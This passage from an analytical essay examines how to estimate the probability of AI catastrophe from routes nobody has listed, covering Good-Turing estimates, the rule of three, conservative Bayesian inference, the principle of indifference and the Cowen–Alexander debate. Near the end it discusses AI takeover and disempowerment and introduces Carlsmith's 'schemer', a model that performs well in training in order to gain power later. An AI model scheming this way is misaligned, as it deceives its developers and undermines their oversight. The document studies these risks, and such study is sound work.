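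The blog post *Don't Worry*, named after the article, explains where the reasoning failed. Engineers can make a reactor possible by slowing neutrons with a moderator, or a bomb possible by choosing a material that fast neutrons split. Evidence that something doesn't happen under known conditions is reassuring only if nobody can change those conditions, or if the result extends smoothly to new ones. The post argues that people make the same mistake when they claim AI will stay safe because present systems are unreliable.

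The physicists of 1940 identified the right danger but gave it too low a probability. Their mistake is a warning about the assessor's 4% more than about q. The case is also memorable because the experts were wrong. Manhattan Project physicists later worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly ruled it out after working through the physics. A fair count would include such cases, along with alarms that came to nothing, but no one seems to have made one. Ruhmkorff's complaint about biased samples applies to stories of failed foresight at least as much as to the history of biology.

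### Why unclear dangers keep their starting credence

*We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* offers another explanation for the pattern in Ord's table. It argues that a reasonable person will worry most about the dangers that are hardest to analyse, even if those dangers are no worse than the others.

Suppose somebody hears about a possible threat to human survival, finds the rough case for it plausible, and assigns a 10% credence to its being a major risk. Understanding the threat fully would then have about a 90% chance of making her less worried. Some threats do become clearer. In the 1960s and 1970s, many serious people feared that overpopulation would bring disaster, but later evidence showed that it wasn't a major risk. For other threats, such evidence never comes, so her credence stays at 10%.

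The essay compares this to two slot machines. Each has a 10% chance of always paying and otherwise never pays. The first has a model number, so a gambler can call the manufacturer, and she will most likely learn that it never pays. The second has no markings, so she can't check it. If she learns that the first never pays, she should be more optimistic about the second, although both started with the same odds.

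One reader replied that 10% is too high a starting point. For 99% of the threats that prompt an initial "maybe", he expected to fall to 1% or less on reflection. Even if the remaining 1% turned out to be certain to kill everyone, the starting credence should be no more than:

0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 100% ≈ 2%

The author answered that 10% was meant only for the few most plausible threats, and that others, such as the collapse of honeybee populations, should start below 1%.

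The newest dangers may be at the top of Ord's table because nobody has had time to learn that they are mild, and that possibility weakens the extrapolation from the table. People have had about 200,000 years to find out that asteroids rarely kill everyone, but only about eighty years to learn how dangerous nuclear weapons are.

The catch-all is an extreme case of a danger that nobody can clarify, because researchers can't study a specific route to catastrophe until somebody has described it. Its starting credence should therefore stay roughly the same. But we can't use the essay's 10% to set that starting credence, because it applies to threats already supported by an argument.

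### What survival says about r

No unforeseen technology has yet ended humanity. Zach Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, turns a fact of this kind into a number. He counts past inventions that would have seemed threatening and asks what their harmlessness implies about the next one. He starts from a Beta prior, a standard way to represent an opinion about an unknown rate. It works as though the reasoner had already seen *a* catastrophes and *b* escapes, where neither has to be a whole number. After n further escapes, the estimated chance of catastrophe is:

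a / (a + b + n)

Freitas-Groff sets a and b to one half each. His estimates then range from 0.61%, with eighty-one harmless inventions, to 6.3%, with about seven. He says the results depend heavily on the prior. The record is more useful for ruling out high rates. If each invention had carried a 5.5% chance of extinction, humanity would have had only about a 1% chance of surviving eighty-one of them.

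However, if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be here to count it. On one view of such selection effects, survivors would always find that no invention had killed everyone, however dangerous the inventions were, so their record is no evidence about the rate. The n in the formula then drops out, and r keeps its starting value. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound.

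Even if survivorship biases the record, people could still look back on an event that killed a tenth of humanity, and no invention of the past century has caused one. Technologies that often threatened extinction would probably have caused some disasters of that size. Permanent disempowerment would also leave witnesses. The clean record is therefore some evidence for a low r, though weaker than the formula suggests.

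None of the past inventions could plan or act against people who tried to switch them off, so their harmlessness is also weak evidence that systems with these abilities will be safe.

### Does AI belong to any class of past cases?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* gives a reason to reject the whole calculation. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a reference class, a set of similar past cases, such as other drivers in the same city. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the causes of the past cases resemble the causes of the new one. For car accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor say, the choice of class might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these is evidence about whether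 people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Freitas-Groff's figures show how much an estimate can depend on the choice of reference class, even when the extinctions counted are the same. About half of all species of large animals died out soon after humans reached them. If humans are the only example of a newly intelligent species, the extinction rate is 50%. If the class is the eight species of great ape, seven of which caused no extinctions, the average falls to about 6%. With all 450 or so primates, it is 0.1%. Across all his classes, his figures for human extinction by 2070 run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. He accepts that opponents can keep countering each other with different reference classes, but thinks the range is still informative and treats it as a starting point.

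Trusting whoever has the best record doesn't solve the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, showing reliably that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts. Any forecaster's r could be ten times too high without our being able to tell from her record.

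Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is convincing for r but much less so for q, which concerns how often people's lists leave out something decisive. People have made many such lists in science, technology and war, and a list of AI scenarios is another. The limits of human imagination caused the old omissions and will cause the new ones, so by Narayanan and Kapoor's own test, the past lists resemble the AI list fairly closely.

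### Putting the record into the example

A high q is easier to defend because the assessor described her routes to catastrophe step by step, and detailed scenarios rarely happen exactly as described. A nuclear assessor in 1950 who listed only blast and fallout would have identified the right weapon but missed nuclear winter. Broader categories would leave fewer gaps, but one as broad as "something goes wrong with AI" is too vague to evaluate.

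But many of the century's surprises won't affect how humanity fares with AI, and those don't count towards q. Without a fair count of past lists, we have to estimate q by judgement. Between 30% and 50% seems reasonable, and 5% is very hard to defend given the record. The economist Tyler Cowen argues that because past technologies were unpredictable, we shouldn't give any single forecast about AI much weight, which also points to a large q.

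If q is 50%, u reaches the 0.1% threshold when r is at least 0.2%. The next table applies the formula to three starting opinions about r. The first is Freitas-Groff's. The other two are invented, and each carries as much weight as ten observed cases.

| Starting estimate of r | r after 7 harmless cases | u | r after 81 harmless cases | u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 3.1% | 0.61% | 0.30% |
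| 1% | 0.59% | 0.29% | 0.11% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.005% |

Three of the six values of u reach the threshold. Someone who begins with r at 0.1% stays below it whether she thinks history contains seven relevant cases or eighty-one, even with q at 100%. Someone who begins with r at 50% stays above it for both counts, even with q at 30%. The number of cases changes the answer only in the middle row.

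## What samples and failed searches say about what has not been found

A q of 30% to 50% is a judgement, but statisticians can do better with a proper sample. A biologist who has trapped butterflies for two years can estimate the chance that the next one will belong to a species she has never caught. An engineer whose software has never failed can put an upper limit on its failure rate. Several organisations already collect reports of AI incidents, and an assessor might hope to apply the same methods to those reports.

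### Counting the kinds seen only once

Suppose the assessor has records of 200 AI incidents (the numbers here are invented) and sorts them by kind. Five kinds occurred 20 times each, four occurred four times each, eight occurred three times, fifteen twice, and thirty once. She wants to know how likely the next incident is to be of a kind not among these 62.

The *Good-Turing estimate* divides the number of kinds seen once by the number of observations:

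P(next observation is of a new kind) ≈ 30 / 200 = 15%

To see why this works, imagine removing one of the 200 incidents at random. Its kind will be missing from the other 199 only if it occurred once, which is true of 30 incidents. So there is a 15% chance that the removed incident would be of a kind new to someone who had seen only the rest.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while working on the German Enigma cipher. Its small bias shrinks as the sample grows, according to *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011). But the estimate can be poor when the unseen kinds are very rare. If every kind in the sample had occurred at least twice, the estimate would be zero, even though rare kinds might still be missing. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that for every estimator, there is some population where the ratio of the estimate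 to the true probability does not approach 1 as data accumulate.

A related formula, the Good-Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new kinds a further sample will contain. Let t be the size of the new sample divided by the size of the old one, and let Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on be the numbers of kinds seen once, twice and so on:

new kinds ≈ tΦ₁ − t²Φ₂ + t³Φ₃ − t⁴Φ₄ + …

For the next 200 incidents, t is 1, and the formula gives 30 − 15 + 8 − 4 − 5 = 14 new kinds. For the next 400, t is 2, and it gives about minus five million, because it subtracts 2²⁰ for each of the five kinds seen 20 times. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) warns that the estimate can become unstable when the new sample is larger than the old one. Smoothed versions of the formula work for somewhat larger new samples, but the rest of the century will probably bring many times as many AI incidents as anyone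 has recorded so far.

The 15% also depends on how finely the assessor sorts incidents. If she grouped incidents only when they involved the same product and the same mistake, nearly every incident would be unique and the estimate would approach 100%. If she used only the four broad types of trouble on her list, the estimate would probably be zero.

Even with a sensible way of sorting, 15% is only the chance that one more incident will be new in some way, so it doesn't estimate q. Minor incidents count too, such as a chatbot embarrassing its owner in a new way. Given enough incidents, a new kind is almost certain to appear, but most new kinds won't affect how humanity fares. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that the existing results cover only the total probability of everything unseen. They don't divide that probability between harmless and disastrous events,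 so they don't estimate r either.

### A probability for a kind without a name

A Bayesian needs a prior that leaves room for new kinds, and the search for one is as old as Bayes' rule. Zabell (1991), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, starts with Richard Price, who published Bayes' essay in 1764. Price imagined throwing a solid with an unknown number of sides. He argued that the first throw shows only that the solid has the side that came up. Pierre-Simon Laplace later gave a rule for cases with a fixed list of t possible kinds. If a kind has occurred n times in N observations, its probability of occurring next is:

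(n + 1) / (N + t)

In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan added one to the denominator, which leaves a probability of 1/(N + t + 1) for a kind that is not on the list.

Zabell describes an urn that produces De Morgan's probabilities. It starts with one ball of each known colour and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back. If the ball was coloured, she adds another of the same colour. If it was black, she adds a ball of a new colour. Common colours tend to become more common, but the black ball always leaves some chance of a new colour.

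If the assessor started with no list of kinds, De Morgan's rule gives a probability of 1/201, or 0.5%, that the next incident will be new. This is far below the Good-Turing figure of 15% because De Morgan gave the black ball the same weight as a single coloured ball. If the black ball instead has the weight of θ coloured balls, the probability is θ/(N + θ), and a θ of about 35 gives 15%. In 200 draws, an urn with that weight would produce on average about 30 kinds that appear only once, which matches the assessor's data. The two methods therefore agree once she has fitted the weight to the record, but without a record the answer depends entirely on the weight she chooses.

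Zabell also explains how someone can have credences about unknown species. A biologist who has never heard of giant pandas can't have an opinion about them, but she can have opinions about patterns that don't name any species, such as how common the most common species in a new region will be, or whether the fifth animal she sees will belong to the same species as the second. Zabell uses a theorem of J. F. C. Kingman to show that credences in such patterns can form a consistent system and that De Morgan's rule belongs to it.

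The theorem applies only if the order of the observations doesn't affect their probability. Two samples with the same number of kinds seen once, the same number seen twice, and so on must be equally probable. This assumption is reasonable for animals in a stable forest, but much less so for AI incidents, because later incidents involve different systems from earlier ones.

### Two hundred incidents without a catastrophe

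None of the 200 incidents was a catastrophe, which is some evidence that catastrophes are rare. Laplace's *rule of succession* is the oldest way to quantify such evidence. Zabell (1989) states it in *The Rule of Succession*: if something has happened m times in a row, the probability that it will happen again is (m + 1)/(m + 2). So the next incident has a 1/202 chance, or about 0.5%, of being a catastrophe. The rule assumes that every possible rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any incidents are observed.

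The same assumption implies that after n cases that fit a generalisation, the probability that the next n + 1 will all fit it is only one half, as *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) points out. After 200 incidents without a catastrophe, the assessor would have to think a catastrophe in the next 201 as likely as not, which few people would accept. The problem is that a uniform prior gives no credence to a rate of exactly zero. Many scholars, including Laplace, recognised that the rule of succession doesn't apply when background knowledge suggests that a generalisation may have no exceptions.

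Drug regulators bound the rate of an event they have not observed without using a prior. If each incident had a chance p of being a catastrophe, the chance of 200 incidents without one would be (1 − p)²⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1.5%. When an event has not occurred in n trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply this *rule of three* to side effects that never appeared in a trial.

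The 1.5% is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate could be a million times lower. The 95% means that if the rate were above 1.5%, a clean record of this length would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. It doesn't mean that the assessor should be 95% confident that the rate is below 1.5%, because that conclusion would require a prior.

A count of zero is stronger evidence when the search was more thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly a trial looked for harm, and how many patients it followed and for how long. Length of follow-up matters for permanent disempowerment because an incident that looked harmless when someone recorded it might turn out to be an early step. The share of the whole that the sample covers also matters. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99% of people have reported whether they were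 burgled with one where only 10% have, with no burglaries reported in either. The incidents recorded so far are more like the 10% sample.

To turn a rate per incident into a credence for the century, the assessor would also need to know how many incidents there will be. Suppose there will be 10,000, each with the same independent chance of being a catastrophe. A catastrophe is practically certain if that chance is 1.5%, but has a probability of only about 1% if it is one in a million, and the clean record is compatible with both rates. To show by the rule of three that the century's risk is below one in a thousand, she would need 30 million incidents without a catastrophe, which would give a bound of one in ten million per incident. That would still be a bound on the total risk from listed and unlisted routes, not an estimate of u.

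### Combining a clean record with partial beliefs

Engineers who assess nuclear protection systems and driverless cars face a similar difficulty, since the failures they worry about are too rare for testing alone to rule out. They usually have other evidence, such as a careful design process, and Bayes' rule can combine it with the test record. But the rule needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that people who force themselves to state a complete prior add assumptions they can't justify. When there have been few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the answer.

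Their alternative is *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and she reports the least favourable conclusion that any of them leads to.

Suppose the AI assessor is 90% confident, on other grounds, that the chance of catastrophe per incident is at most one in a million. She wants to claim that it is at most one in a thousand. The worst prior that fits her belief puts 90% of the probability on exactly one in a million. It puts the other 10% just above one in a thousand, because among the rates that would make her claim false, this one makes a clean record most likely. After n incidents without a catastrophe, her confidence in the claim should be at least:

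0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ / [0.9 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻³)ⁿ]

After 200 incidents this comes to 91.7%, so she had nearly all of it before she looked at the record. She would need about 2,400 clean incidents to reach 99%.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much a complete prior can affect a result without the assessor noticing. They asked how many runs without a failure would justify 99% confidence that the next 46 runs will also succeed. With Laplace's uniform prior, the answer is 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates. Under the worst prior consistent with those probabilities, the answer is 46,861. The tenfold difference comes entirely from details of the uniform prior that an assessor may have had no reason to believe.

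Salako and Muhammad add that the most conservative prior for one claim may not be the most conservative for another. The method also can't supply the initial belief. An engineer can base her 90% on the record of similar systems built in similar ways, but the AI assessor has no such record for catastrophes.

### Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in tests

AI developers test a model on far fewer queries than users will send it after release, so a harmful behaviour that never appeared in testing may appear in use. Recent work tries to forecast how often this will happen, and it draws more information from a small sample than the rule of three does.

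*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the query will produce a particular behaviour. The rule of three treats each test only as a pass or fail, while elicitation probabilities also distinguish a query that almost never produces the behaviour from one that produces it once in a thousand attempts. The paper extrapolates from the highest values in the test set to the larger number of queries in deployment. This method successfully predicted the frequency of behaviours that had not appeared during evaluation.

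The forecasts depend heavily on the curve used to describe the extremes. One method fitted a curve to the tail of the distribution, and another assumed a log-normal distribution, a standard skewed curve. The log-normal method moderately underestimated the extreme values, so its forecasts of how often the behaviour would occur were far too low.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) calculates the chance that at least one future query will be dangerous. Let s be the share of queries whose risk exceeds some threshold. The chance that the worst of n queries exceeds it is:

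1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If one query in 10,000 is above the threshold, a tester who tries 100 will probably find none, but users who send 10,000 have a 63% chance of hitting at least one.

Both methods require the tester to say in advance which behaviour she is looking for. They can help estimate the probability of an event someone has described, such as a model giving instructions for a particular weapon, but not of a development nobody has described.

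### When the next case comes from a different source

All these calculations treat future cases as draws from the same source as past ones. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) sets up the Good-Turing problem with independent draws from one fixed population. The rule of three requires a constant rate, and the forecasts of model behaviour require users' queries to resemble the test queries.

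The population that AI incidents come from keeps changing. Developers replace their models with ones that can do new things, and people find new uses for them, including criminal ones. Developers also fix many of the failures they see, so the most common kinds in the record may be the least likely to recur. If only systems above some level of ability could cause a catastrophe, we could learn almost nothing about the rate above that level from a record of weaker systems, however many incidents it contained. Similarly, the French physicists of 1940 could have repeated their uranium experiment indefinitely without learning what would happen in a material that fast neutrons can split.

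Salako and Muhammad report that their conservative results can change significantly if failures are slightly correlated, instead of independent as assumed.

Researchers who assess driverless cars have tried to deal with systems that change. Zhao and colleagues treat the failure rates before and after an update as two separate unknowns and ask the assessor how she believes they are related. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later work that uses safe driving before a change as evidence of safety afterwards, assuming that the change was an improvement. That assumption is often reasonable for a car. But people who disagree about AI risk are arguing about whether more capable systems will be safer or more dangerous than earlier ones, so an assessor who made the same assumption about AI would be assuming the answer.

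The tools are useful for narrower questions, such as how often a particular model will give a particular kind of bad answer next month, but they barely change q and r for the whole century.

### What a long, unsuccessful search is worth

A failed search for other possibilities can also be evidence about whether any exist. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, defend a form of reasoning that physicists often use. When scientists can't yet test a theory, but have searched hard for another that would fit the data equally well and found none, they count that failure as evidence for the theory. Physicists were confident they would observe the Higgs particle partly because nobody had found a workable alternative to the mechanism behind it.

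Dawid and colleagues prove that such a failure raises the probability of the theory, under five assumptions:

- Given the number of alternatives, the failed search has no further bearing on whether the theory is right.
- The difficulty of the problem is independent of the number of alternatives.
- Having more alternatives never makes a failed search more likely, and greater difficulty never makes it less likely.
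- Having more alternatives never makes it more likely that the scientists already have the right theory.
- For at least two numbers of alternatives that the reasoner considers possible, the smaller makes both a failed search and the truth of the theory strictly more probable.

In the proof, a failed search suggests that there are few alternatives, and if there are few, scientists are more likely to have found the right theory. This holds even for someone who suspects that there are infinitely many alternatives, provided she isn't certain of it. The proof is only a partial answer to those who, like Kyle Stanford, stress unconceived theories, because it shows only that a failed search is some evidence for a theory.

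How much a failed search counts for depends on why it failed. There may be nothing to find, or the problem may be too hard for the people searching. Dawid and colleagues accept that a failure to find alternatives to a theory may support the second explanation more than it supports the theory. They suggest that a research programme's past successes could help to show how many alternatives there usually are, but they point out that philosophy has no record of empirical tests to base such estimates on. Forecasts of AI catastrophe have no such record either.

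The argument can be run on the search for routes to catastrophe. Suppose the assessor's u is 3%, as in the earlier example, and a long search then turns up no convincing route beyond her four. She thinks that, if a catastrophe by an unlisted route lay ahead, the search would have had an 80% chance of finding the route if such routes are easy to find, and a 10% chance if they are hard. If she considers these equally likely, the search would have missed the route 55% of the time. By Bayes' rule, u falls to:

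(3% × 0.55) / (3% × 0.55 + 97%) ≈ 1.7%

If she is sure that such routes are hard to find, u falls only to 2.7%. For u to fall below the 0.1% threshold, the search must have had about a 97% chance of finding the route. It is hard to believe that any search so far had so high a chance, particularly if the route would depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

The theorem's assumption that the difficulty of finding alternatives does not depend on how many exist is also doubtful here. An AI system far more capable than people would probably have more ways to defeat them, and those ways would be harder for people to think of. If so, a human search is most likely to fail when there are the most ways to find, and its failure is weaker evidence of safety than the theorem suggests.

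The same argument also works in the other direction. Researchers have looked for a convincing guarantee that highly capable AI systems will be safe and haven't found one. Suppose the assessor starts with 50% credence that a workable guarantee exists, and gives this search the same chances of success as the first search. Her credence falls to 35%, or to 47% if she is sure the problem is hard. Someone who finds the first failure reassuring should find the second worrying, unless she can explain why one search was more likely to succeed.

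A guarantee has to rule out every route to catastrophe, while a catastrophe needs only one route, so a guarantee should be harder to find and the failure to find one is less surprising. People also use many technologies safely without a guarantee, so its absence raises r only modestly. These points make the search for routes somewhat more informative than the search for guarantees, but not nearly enough to reach the 97% that the assessor would need.

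### Writing the missing scenarios

If the search for scenarios has been too casual to be informative, one response is to organise it properly, as Carpenter and colleagues propose in *Dark Speculation*. They divide catastrophic events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but that haven't happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Events move between these groups in one direction only. Someone imagines a new event, or it happens before anyone has imagined it, and nobody forgets it afterwards.

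Carpenter and colleagues base their proposal on the US government's terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 the programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. For AI, an agency would write similarly detailed scenarios, and a separate group of underwriters would estimate how often each event would happen and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine the estimates, publish them and then write another scenario.

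Their mathematical model separates small, continuous changes in losses from sudden jumps, which represent catastrophes. The jumps arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each causes an average loss ξ, so the expected loss per year is λ × ξ. Their estimator adds up these products for observed and imagined events. They compare it with the estimate of an analyst who doesn't speculate, and who takes account of an imagined risk only with probability π. On average, her estimate is lower by:

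(1 − π) × λ × ξ

Suppose the underwriters expect an imagined event once in 50 years, with losses of $100 billion, which averages $2 billion a year. If π is 25%, the other analyst's figure is too low by $1.5 billion a year on average. She also underestimates how widely losses could vary. Carpenter and colleagues show that her disadvantage is greatest at the beginning and shrinks if she gradually learns of the same risks by other means.

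This comparison measures her error against the speculative estimate, not the truth, so it doesn't show that speculation helps unless the underwriters' figures are roughly right. No catastrophe has been observed that could be used to check those figures. Carpenter and colleagues allow for random errors in the estimated losses, which make the estimate less precise without biasing it. They also consider underwriters who are too anxious and greatly exaggerate a risk. An analyst who ignored the story could do better in that case. Keeping the writers and the underwriters separate is meant to reduce this danger, because people find it easier to doubt a story they didn't write.

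The model also treats catastrophes as independent, but they may cluster, for instance after attackers discover a new technique. A misaligned AI system could choose harmful actions because people hadn't imagined them, and published scenarios would help it do so. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret.

The assessor could apply the Good-Turing estimate to the scenarios themselves. If separate teams wrote 200 scenarios and 30 kinds appeared only once, the next scenario would have about a 15% chance of being of a new kind. This would be a useful measure of how much imagining remains. But writers who have read the same books tend to miss the same things, and the estimate would not cover scenarios that none of them could think of.

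*Dark Speculation* does not estimate that remainder either. Each round of stories would move some credence from u to the listed routes, but Carpenter and colleagues treat the unimagined part of the risk as an input from outside the model, so an assessor would still have to choose a prior for it after any number of rounds. They also warn that people who know they have speculated may underestimate it.

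## Giving every possibility equal weight

An assessor with no evidence on which to base a prior might use the *principle of indifference*, under which possibilities get equal credence when nothing favours one over another. Each of n possibilities then gets 1/n. Laplace's rule of succession applies this principle to rates.

Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, gives a simple argument for giving possibilities equal weight. Suppose the probability of a claim measures how much reason someone has to believe it. If she had more reason to believe A than B, she would have a reason to prefer A. So if she has no reason to prefer either, she has equal reason to believe both, and they are equally probable.

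The difficulty is deciding what counts as one possibility. Suppose an assessor wants to use the principle to choose r, the chance of catastrophe if an unlisted development decides the outcome. If she divides the outcomes into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", r is 50%. If she distinguishes catastrophe, recoverable disaster, little change, modest progress and great prosperity, r is 20%. She could also get 1% by dividing the outcomes without a catastrophe into ninety-nine kinds, or 96% by dividing catastrophe into ninety-six kinds and leaving the other four outcomes whole.

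| Division of the outcomes | r | u if q = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, and one other | 50% | 15% |
| Catastrophe, and four others | 20% | 6% |
| Catastrophe, and ninety-nine others | 1% | 0.3% |
| Ninety-six kinds of catastrophe, and four others | 96% | 28.8% |

She learns nothing about AI by moving from one row to another. All four values of u reach the 0.1% threshold, but she could get a value below it by counting catastrophe as one of 301 outcomes.

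### Three answers about one circle

Some ways of dividing the possibilities are plainly contrived. Huemer imagines telling you that he has a playing card in his pocket. The probability that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. But someone could divide the possibilities into a three, a four or something else, and then divide the fours into clubs and non-clubs. Giving equal weight to the options at each step yields 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. Hardly anyone would find this convincing, because a pack divides naturally into 52 cards.

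Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that there can be several natural ways to divide a problem into possibilities. He considered an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, and a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) drawn at random. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

- Pick the two endpoints at random. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first endpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the second endpoint falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
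- Pick a radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if the point is on the inner half of the radius. The probability is 1/2.
- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

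Each calculation is correct, but the answers differ because each calculation spreads probability evenly over something different: the position of an endpoint, the distance from the centre, or the position of the midpoint. If a machine were drawing the chords, we could find out how it worked and choose the matching answer. An assessor doesn't know what process will produce the future of AI, so she can't choose an answer this way.

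### Counting causes instead of effects

Huemer thinks the principle is defensible if we give equal probabilities only to the possibilities that are most basic in the order of explanation. Causes are more basic than their effects, and parts are more basic than the whole.

In one of Huemer's examples, somebody draws a marble from a bag that contains only red, blue or green marbles. He makes sure a lamp is on if the marble is red, and off otherwise. Dividing the possibilities into "on" and "off" gives the lamp a 50% chance of being on, while starting with the three colours gives it a 1/3 chance. Under Huemer's rule, the chance is 1/3, because the colour explains the state of the lamp.

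The rule also works for some continuous quantities. Sue takes between one and two hours to drive 100 miles. If all durations are equally likely, there is a 1/2 chance that she took less than an hour and a half. If all speeds between 50 and 100 miles per hour are equally likely, the chance is 2/3. Huemer chooses 2/3 because her speed explains how long the journey took.

A catastrophe, like the lamp being on, would be an effect. It would depend on what AI systems can do, what they pursue and how people respond. Under Huemer's rule, the assessor therefore can't set r at 50% just because a catastrophe either happens or doesn't. She should count the possible causes and see how many lead to catastrophe. But when the causes are developments nobody has listed, she doesn't know which possibilities to count.

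Huemer suggests handling this kind of ignorance by using the most basic level one is aware of, then revising one's credences on discovering a deeper one, as chemists might have done on learning that atoms have parts. This is sensible advice for chemists, but it would make r depend on what the assessor happens to have thought of, and she introduced u to allow for what she hasn't thought of.

Even when the level of explanation is known, there may be several ways to divide up the possibilities. Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, suggests that defenders of the principle could add a further condition. The possibilities must either be as specific as that level allows or each contain the same number of possibilities that are that specific. The four suits in a pack of cards meet this condition because each contains thirteen cards. "The three of clubs" and "any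 other card" do not, because the first covers one card and the second covers fifty-one.

A catch-all hypothesis can't pass Smithson's test, since nobody can state or count the specific possibilities it contains. So the assessor can't set q at 50% by treating "on my list" and "not on my list" as equally likely, or find r by treating catastrophic and harmless unlisted developments the same way. She might still be able to justify these figures, but only with evidence.

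### Is catastrophe just one future among many?

Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2023 about what follows from not knowing how AI will turn out. Cowen (2023) began the exchange on 27 March with a blog post, *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*. He wrote that because past technologies were so unpredictable, the right response to predictions of AI catastrophe is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. On this view, an AI catastrophe is a distant possibility, but so is every other future anyone can imagine, so we shouldn't be impressed that it is one of them.

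Alexander replied with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to conclude from "we can't predict anything about this" that "it will be fine". He imagines that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy uranium or colonise Venus, or they might have died long ago. If someone lists a hundred such possibilities and the aliens kill everybody in only one, it doesn't follow that the danger is 1%. If it did, anyone could halve the estimate by thinking of another hundred harmless possibilities.

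He objects that the items on such a list are neither equally specific nor equally likely. "The aliens want to study us" covers far more possibilities than a story in which their religion makes them give gingerbread to one civilisation every 555 galactic years. He adds that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", should give it 50%, and that any other figure needs a specific argument.

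Cowen's case is stronger than the fallacy suggests. He says that destruction is easier to describe than success, because a good future requires many things to fit together in ways that are hard to foresee. If so, people will imagine too many catastrophes, and anyone who gives their scenarios equal weight will overestimate the danger. He also has reasons for his practical conclusion besides a low probability of catastrophe. He thinks that the long period without radical technological change is ending anyway, that international cooperation to slow AI isn't available, and that AI could help with other existential risks. He supports work on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

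But even if each specific scenario is unlikely, as Cowen claims, catastrophe may still be likely. If there are a hundred equally likely futures and thirty-three of them end in extinction, each future has a probability of only 1%, but extinction has a probability of 33%, which is also Alexander's estimate. To show that catastrophe is unlikely, Cowen would have to show that few of the possible futures are catastrophic, which requires more than agnosticism about which one will happen.

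Alexander's 50% has the opposite problem. Suppose we know nothing about why the starship has come and apply his rule to three statements: the aliens will kill everyone, they only want to study us, and they only want uranium. Each would get 50%, for a total of 150%. But at most one of them can be true, so their credences can't sum to more than 100%.

The rule is more plausible for bloxors because we don't understand the statement well enough to distinguish it from its negation. We understand "AI will cause a catastrophe" well enough to know that it requires a particular kind of ending and that many different endings would make it false. Alexander doesn't use the rule to estimate the risk from AI, and he says his 33% comes from thinking about the question for a long time. He is right that uncertainty doesn't make the probability of a danger small, but it doesn't make it 50% either. Both the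 small probability and the 50% come from a choice about what to count, since Cowen's readers count futures and Alexander counts a statement and its negation.

### Counting an AI system's possible goals

A more technical argument relies on counting the goals an AI system might have. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a typical version, which it calls the Anna Karenina principle: there is only one way to give an AI system the right goals, but many ways to get them wrong. If this argument worked, it would be very useful for estimating u, because it would cover harmful goals that nobody has thought of.

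Even if nearly all the goals an AI system could have were undesirable, we wouldn't know what share of them would lead to catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that some writers call a goal misaligned if it is merely undesirable from a human point of view. An argument that humanity will lose power needs a much stronger sense of the word. An AI system that cares too much about tidy code has an undesirable goal, but it may never threaten anybody.

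Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines a version that tries to fill this gap. He defines a *schemer* as an AI system that performs well in training because it expects this to help it, or other AI systems, gain power later. Developers train a model by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the model's internal numbers to improve its performance. The argument concerns what kinds of model could end up with high scores.

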